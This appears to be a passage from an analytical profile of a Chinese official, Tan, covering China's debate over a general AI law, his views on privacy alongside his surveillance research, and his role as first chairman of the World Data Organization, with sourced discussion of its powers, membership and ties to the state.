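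The science ministry had asked for such committees in draft guidance published in July 2021, four months before the paper appeared, so the resemblance doesn't show that the paper had any influence.

Self-driving cars have a similar history. Tan raised them in 2018 and again in 2021. In August 2026 the NPC Standing Committee reviewed a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as reported in Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). But the police ministry had already put forward an article on the subject in March 2021. China's responses to his other examples vary:

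| Problem Tan named in 2018 | What China has done |
|---|---|
| Personal information | Passed the Personal Information Protection Law in 2021 |
| Bias and discrimination | Banned unreasonable price differences set by algorithms, in the same law |
| Rights in AI-made content | Left it largely to courts; one in Beijing recognised copyright in an AI-made image in 2023 |
| AI as a legal subject | Passed no law that makes it one |

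Courts continue to fill such gaps. The Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI in 2026, according to China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026).

### Whether China needs a general AI law

China has no general AI law yet. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced that entry in 2025 with a vaguer reference to legislation on AI's healthy development. Deputies kept asking for an AI law. Changhao writes in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that they filed 268 bills in 2025 and that the committee reports contained no meaningful news on the AI law.

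The project revived in 2026. According to the technology news site IT之家 (2026), a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said on 31 July that China would speed up work on an AI law. In November, Caixin (2026) reported that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, and noted that no national AI law yet existed.

Legal scholars have published draft laws, which are easy to mistake for government bills. One draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and would let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases. By 2024 most academics favoured speeding up legislation, though they disagreed about its aims and contents, according to the editors' introduction to Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues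 (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*.

Chen Gang, an NPC deputy and Party secretary of Guangxi, argued in 2025 that lawmakers should deal with problems as they arise and wait for AI to mature before legislating. He warned that premature laws could backfire if no one could enforce them, according to Zou (2025), in *Senior Guangxi official suggests using AI to combat telecom fraud*.

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin argue instead that the risks of AI differ so much between industries that a general law would have to be vague. They prefer to start with rules for each sector, informed by court cases and local trials, and pass a comprehensive law later. Tan and his co-authors took a similar position in 2021. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative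 Approach* (2026) recommends that lawmakers keep legislating in small, quick steps.

The argument for waiting until the technology matures looks the weakest, because AI is changing too fast for anyone to say when that will be. The argument from differences between industries is stronger, but relying on ministry rules, such as those on deep synthesis and labelling, limits the penalties. Where no higher law applies, a ministry's rules can generally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large technology company. Zhi and Dai accept part of this point, since they want some of the existing rules raised to higher-level legislation to make them easier to enforce.

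### Privacy and his surveillance research

Tan's warning about privacy is in tension with his research on identifying people and interpreting security footage. In the 2018 lecture, he listed loss of privacy among AI's dangers, but he also credited demand for security monitoring and identity recognition with driving technical breakthroughs, and named security monitoring as a field in which Chinese companies led the world.

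The two positions are compatible if he was worried mainly about companies and criminals. The Chinese phrase he used for loss of privacy suggests secrets leaking out, which is a complaint about careless or dishonest handling of data, not about how much the state collects. The 2021 paper fits this reading. It recommends techniques that let organisations analyse data without seeing all of it, and raises concerns about algorithms that help decide who stays in jail before trial, but it doesn't discuss cameras or face recognition.

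Chinese law makes a similar distinction. The Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places if public security requires them and signs announce them. Rules that took effect in June 2025 stop businesses from making face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would do. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms, so they would not apply to much of the kind of work Tan does.

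None of this addresses the stronger objection that state surveillance can harm people even when no data leaks and every camera has a sign. Tan has not responded to that objection in any statement found so far.

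## Data governance and his leadership of the World Data Organization

Since March 2026 Tan's main public role has been in data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share, move and use data. On 30 March the World Data Organization (WDO) held its first general meeting in Beijing. Members adopted a charter and elected a council and a board of supervisors, and the council then chose the leaders, according to Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026). Tan became the council's first chairman, a title some English sources translate as "president". Yang Jie, a former chairman of the state-owned phone company China Mobile, became secretary-general.

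### What the organisation can and cannot do

The WDO has a general assembly, a council, a secretariat and a supervisory board. Its members are companies, universities, think tanks and other institutions rather than states, and nearly 70% are companies, according to *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as "WTO for Data"*, a note from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The charter gives the WDO practical tasks, such as collecting the world's data rules in one place, advising companies on complying with them, training and certifying people, and hosting a World Data Congress.

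The nickname in SESEC's title is misleading, because the WDO has no treaty and no judges. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are governments bound by treaties. If one breaks the rules, another can take it to a panel of judges and may win permission to impose retaliatory tariffs, although this system has worked badly since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges. WDO officials drew the contrast themselves in *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing*, telling Cheng (2026) that the WDO would not set binding rules but would coordinate policy, recommend standards and help members build skills. *Why we need a World Data Organization. Now*, by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, had earlier proposed a body of the same name that was closer to the WTO, with the United States and like-minded allies as members.

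Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to send ordinary personal data on 300,000 customers to its office in Germany this year. Under Chinese rules in force since March 2024, it must either file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certificate. For more than a million customers it would need a government security assessment, and for fewer than 100,000 it would usually need none of these. The WDO could explain the rules and supply model paperwork, which would save the company some legal fees, but it has no binding power and so could not waive any of the requirements.

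The law firm Alston & Bird thinks the WDO could set itself up as an alternative to the European Union's "adequacy" decisions and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules. Adequacy decisions let personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws the EU trusts. Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, companies in the United States and several Asia-Pacific economies get certified against a common standard. Both arrangements depend on governments accepting the results, and a WDO certificate would need the same acceptance before it made any transfer legal.

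### His case for sharing data

At the launch, Tan said that the "current wave of artificial intelligence is driven by data" and that making full use of data was a challenge for all of humanity that needed "a globally recognized platform", according to CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that he linked this to weak growth, saying that traditional trade and investment now yielded diminishing returns.

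He set out the longer version on 8 June 2026 in a signed article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Most of it is about development. He argued that the United States and a few multinational companies control the profitable steps, from collecting data and training algorithms to running platforms and selling the results. Developing countries lack infrastructure, money and skilled people, so they supply raw data and earn little from it. He called this "data colonialism". He also complained that rules differ between countries, so a company entering several markets has to pay repeatedly for data storage, transfers and audits.

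His remedies were shared infrastructure, compatible standards, joint training programmes and more negotiation through the United Nations and the WDO. He wanted countries to respect each other's traditions of data governance, which implies making different rules work together rather than replacing them with one global law.

Tan is right that data is unequally distributed, but sharing it more freely would fix only part of the problem. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI developers train on, while Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, makes up well under 1%. Anyone can already download Common Crawl for free, but the web has too little Hindi text, and someone has to produce more. Computing power, another of the essentials Tan named in 2018, is scarce too. Sharing would probably do more for narrower projects, such as comparing hospital records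 on a rare disease, where no country has enough cases of its own.

His criticism of other countries is also selective. He accused the United States of using "digital freedom" as a cover for dominance and the EU of using strict laws to spread its rules abroad, but he did not mention China's own limits on sending data abroad. Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, called the Chinese system one of the most restrictive and summed up its strategy as "control the outflow, expand the inflow". The United States has also restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China. Tan's complaint about fragmentation is fair, but his own government also contributes to it.

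### Security, privacy and responsible use

Tan treated security separately and more briefly. It is one of the five reasons he gave in the *People's Daily* for better data governance, one of the five problems he identified and one of his six recommendations. He warned that data can leak or be misused, altered or forged as it crosses borders. He also listed biased algorithms, deepfakes, misuse of models and data poisoning, which means planting bad examples in a model's training data.

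His main point was that these harms spread along a chain of companies and countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Suppose someone uses a model built in one country to make a fake video, posts it on a platform based in a second and ruins a person's reputation in a third. Each country's regulators may have part of the evidence but lack power over everyone involved. Tan said that existing systems, built mostly around local regulators, were too slow at assigning blame, tracing evidence and compensating victims. He asked for early warnings, security reviews and quick joint responses, but did not say which country's law should apply or who should pay.

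Tan mentioned privacy only once in the article, as one item in a list of things to coordinate, though he had named it among AI's dangers in 2018. He said nothing about limits on governments' access to data, an important omission given that he wants foreign institutions to trust a platform in Beijing.

### The first eight months

On 17 September 2026 the WDO set up five specialist committees by a resolution of its council, China Central Television reported, though the secretariat still had to do much of the work of getting them started. The committees then began work at different times:

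| Committee | Launch |
|---|---|
| China–ASEAN data cooperation | Nanning, 17 September |
| Open-source data | Hangzhou, during a trade expo on 23–27 September |
| Digital shipping and trade | Shanghai, 30 October |
| Healthcare | Beijing, by 21 November |
| Energy | No launch reported so far |

The Hangzhou date comes from Xinhua's *منظمة البيانات العالمية تنشئ 5 فروع جديدة* (2026). According to Xinhua, the healthcare committee brings together nearly 100 institutions, including drug companies and hospitals, and has ten working groups. It plans to work on standards, uses of AI and help for developing countries.

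The shipping committee has the most concrete starting point. Its leader, the state-owned Shanghai Data Group, already runs a digital trade system that connects to several national ministries and has more than 200 applications, including trade finance, Xinhua reported. The committee wants countries to recognise each other's electronic trade documents. One such document is the bill of lading, which a carrier issues for cargo. It can prove who is entitled to the goods, and banks lend against it. If the buyer's country recognises only paper, someone has to courier the original while the ship is at sea. Even if the committee agrees on a file format, each country has to change its own law to give the electronic version the same legal force as paper.

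On 4 November the WDO signed a memorandum of understanding with the DONA Foundation at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. DONA is a Geneva non-profit that coordinates the Handle System, which gives digital objects permanent names. A handle has a prefix and a suffix, as in 10.1000/182. Software first queries a global registry to find the server responsible for the prefix 10.1000, then queries that server for the record of item 182, which includes the item's current location. If the file moves, its owner updates the record and the name stays the same. A hospital could give a dataset a handle and list in the handle's record who may use the data and on what terms.

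The WDO and the DONA Foundation agreed to cooperate on international standards, new technology, training and linking data infrastructure, according to *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录* (Gao, 2026). In the same article, Tan said that the five committees would help connect infrastructure and let more people share in digital development. The announcement included no projects, budget or deadlines, and nothing published about the WDO's work so far mentions a finished standard or a shared dataset.

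### How many members?

The WDO claimed over 200 members from more than 40 countries at its founding. Xinhua's October report on the shipping committee gave only "a hundred-odd" (百余家), which in Chinese normally means somewhat over 100 but under 200.

The March figure is better supported. Several outlets carried it with the same details, while the October figure appears in passing, without a source, in a story about something else. Its reporters may have been careless, or they may have counted only members who had completed some formal step. There is no report of members leaving. A full public membership list would resolve the discrepancy, but the WDO had not released one at its launch.

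The list would also show how votes are divided among countries. The WDO says that its members have equal voting rights, which would give countries with more members more votes. For example, if it has 200 members from 40 countries, and every country except China has two members, China's 122 members would hold 61% of the votes. The real split may be quite different.

### Is it independent?

The WDO calls itself non-governmental, which seems accurate as a description of its legal form, since institutions join voluntarily and no treaty created it. But the Chinese state has been closely involved from the first day. Xi Jinping sent a message promising that China would support the organisation and work with all parties to "forge consensus on data governance rules", according to Xinhua's *Xi congratulates World Data Organization on its inauguration* (2026). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the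 Party's top leaders, read the message aloud. He said it embodied Xi's "earnest expectations" for the body, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for enhancing global data governance* (2026).

The WDO's working ties with government bodies are stronger evidence than speeches like these, which could be ceremonial, since governments often welcome organisations that settle in their capitals. The Cyberspace Administration hosted the Wuzhen data forum with the WDO and the National Data Group. China Radio International reported that the National Data Administration announced the China–ASEAN committee. The National Data Administration also promised to support the healthcare committee's international work. Four days before the WDO's launch, it had mentioned a new department for international data governance in a budget report. Alston & Bird take this as a possible sign that Beijing sees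 the WDO as useful to its diplomacy.

Tan himself is another tie to the Party. In June the *People's Daily* still identified him as Party secretary of Nanjing University. The newspaper is careful with officials' titles, so he probably kept that post for some time after the WDO's founding, contrary to accounts that he left in March. If so, the WDO, a non-governmental body, had a serving Party official as its first chairman.

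Huanqiu, a news site linked to the state-run Global Times, answered doubts about the WDO's independence by insisting that it is not any one country's "private plot". Xinhua was less careful in its coverage of the shipping committee and wrote of creating a "Chinese solution" that others could copy.

An international body can be useful despite close ties to one government. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, worked under a contract with the US government until 2016, and other countries used its services while complaining about the arrangement. Such ties are a bigger problem for the WDO, which aims to be a "trust anchor" for data that crosses borders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, presumably including the WDO, which is registered in Beijing. Cory argued that no independent court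 in China could restrain the state's access to data, though he also cited a more cautious reading of the law by the legal translator Jeremy Daum, who doubts that it requires organisations to take an active part in gathering information.

### Critics and supporters

The sharpest criticism of Tan's own role came from Arran Hope, listed by the Jamestown Foundation as editor of its journal China Brief. In June 2026, China Brief published his article "U.S.-Sanctioned United Front Figure Leads World Data Organization". "United front" refers to the Party's work to win over people and groups outside it. The Liaison Office in Hong Kong, where Tan was a deputy director, does a good deal of this work, but little is known about his own duties there, so there is less evidence for applying the label to Tan than to the office.

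Tan is under US sanctions, which affects how American institutions can deal with the WDO. The US Treasury does not usually treat an organisation as blocked merely because a sanctioned person leads it, but the ban on dealing with that person still applies when he acts for someone else. An American university could therefore probably join the WDO but should not sign a contract that bears Tan's signature, and many universities would stay away to be safe.

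The WDO also has foreign supporters. Muhammadou Kah, a Gambian diplomat who chairs the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, said at the launch that data helps people "only if access is equitable and capacity is built", according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Ambassador Kah Featured at the World Data Organization*. He also said the WDO would let countries take part in decisions on global data governance. That description is generous, because the WDO's members are institutions and its decisions are not binding. In *Behold! The World Data Organization*, the blogger onibaba saw the size and range of the founding membership as a sign that the WDO was a serious entrant into a field that Western-led bodies had claimed without others' consent.

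Cory took Kah's appearance as a sign that the UN sees the WDO as a relevant forum, though one official's speech is weak evidence. He described the WDO as part of a long-term plan for a digital order led by China or friendly to it, and thought it had enough members to shape agendas even without binding powers. But he conceded that it might achieve little, as he said China's earlier Global Cross-Border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative had. The WDO aims to be an influential global hub by about 2030. Cory advised the commission to assess its progress toward that goal every year and to watch which developing countries join and on what terms.
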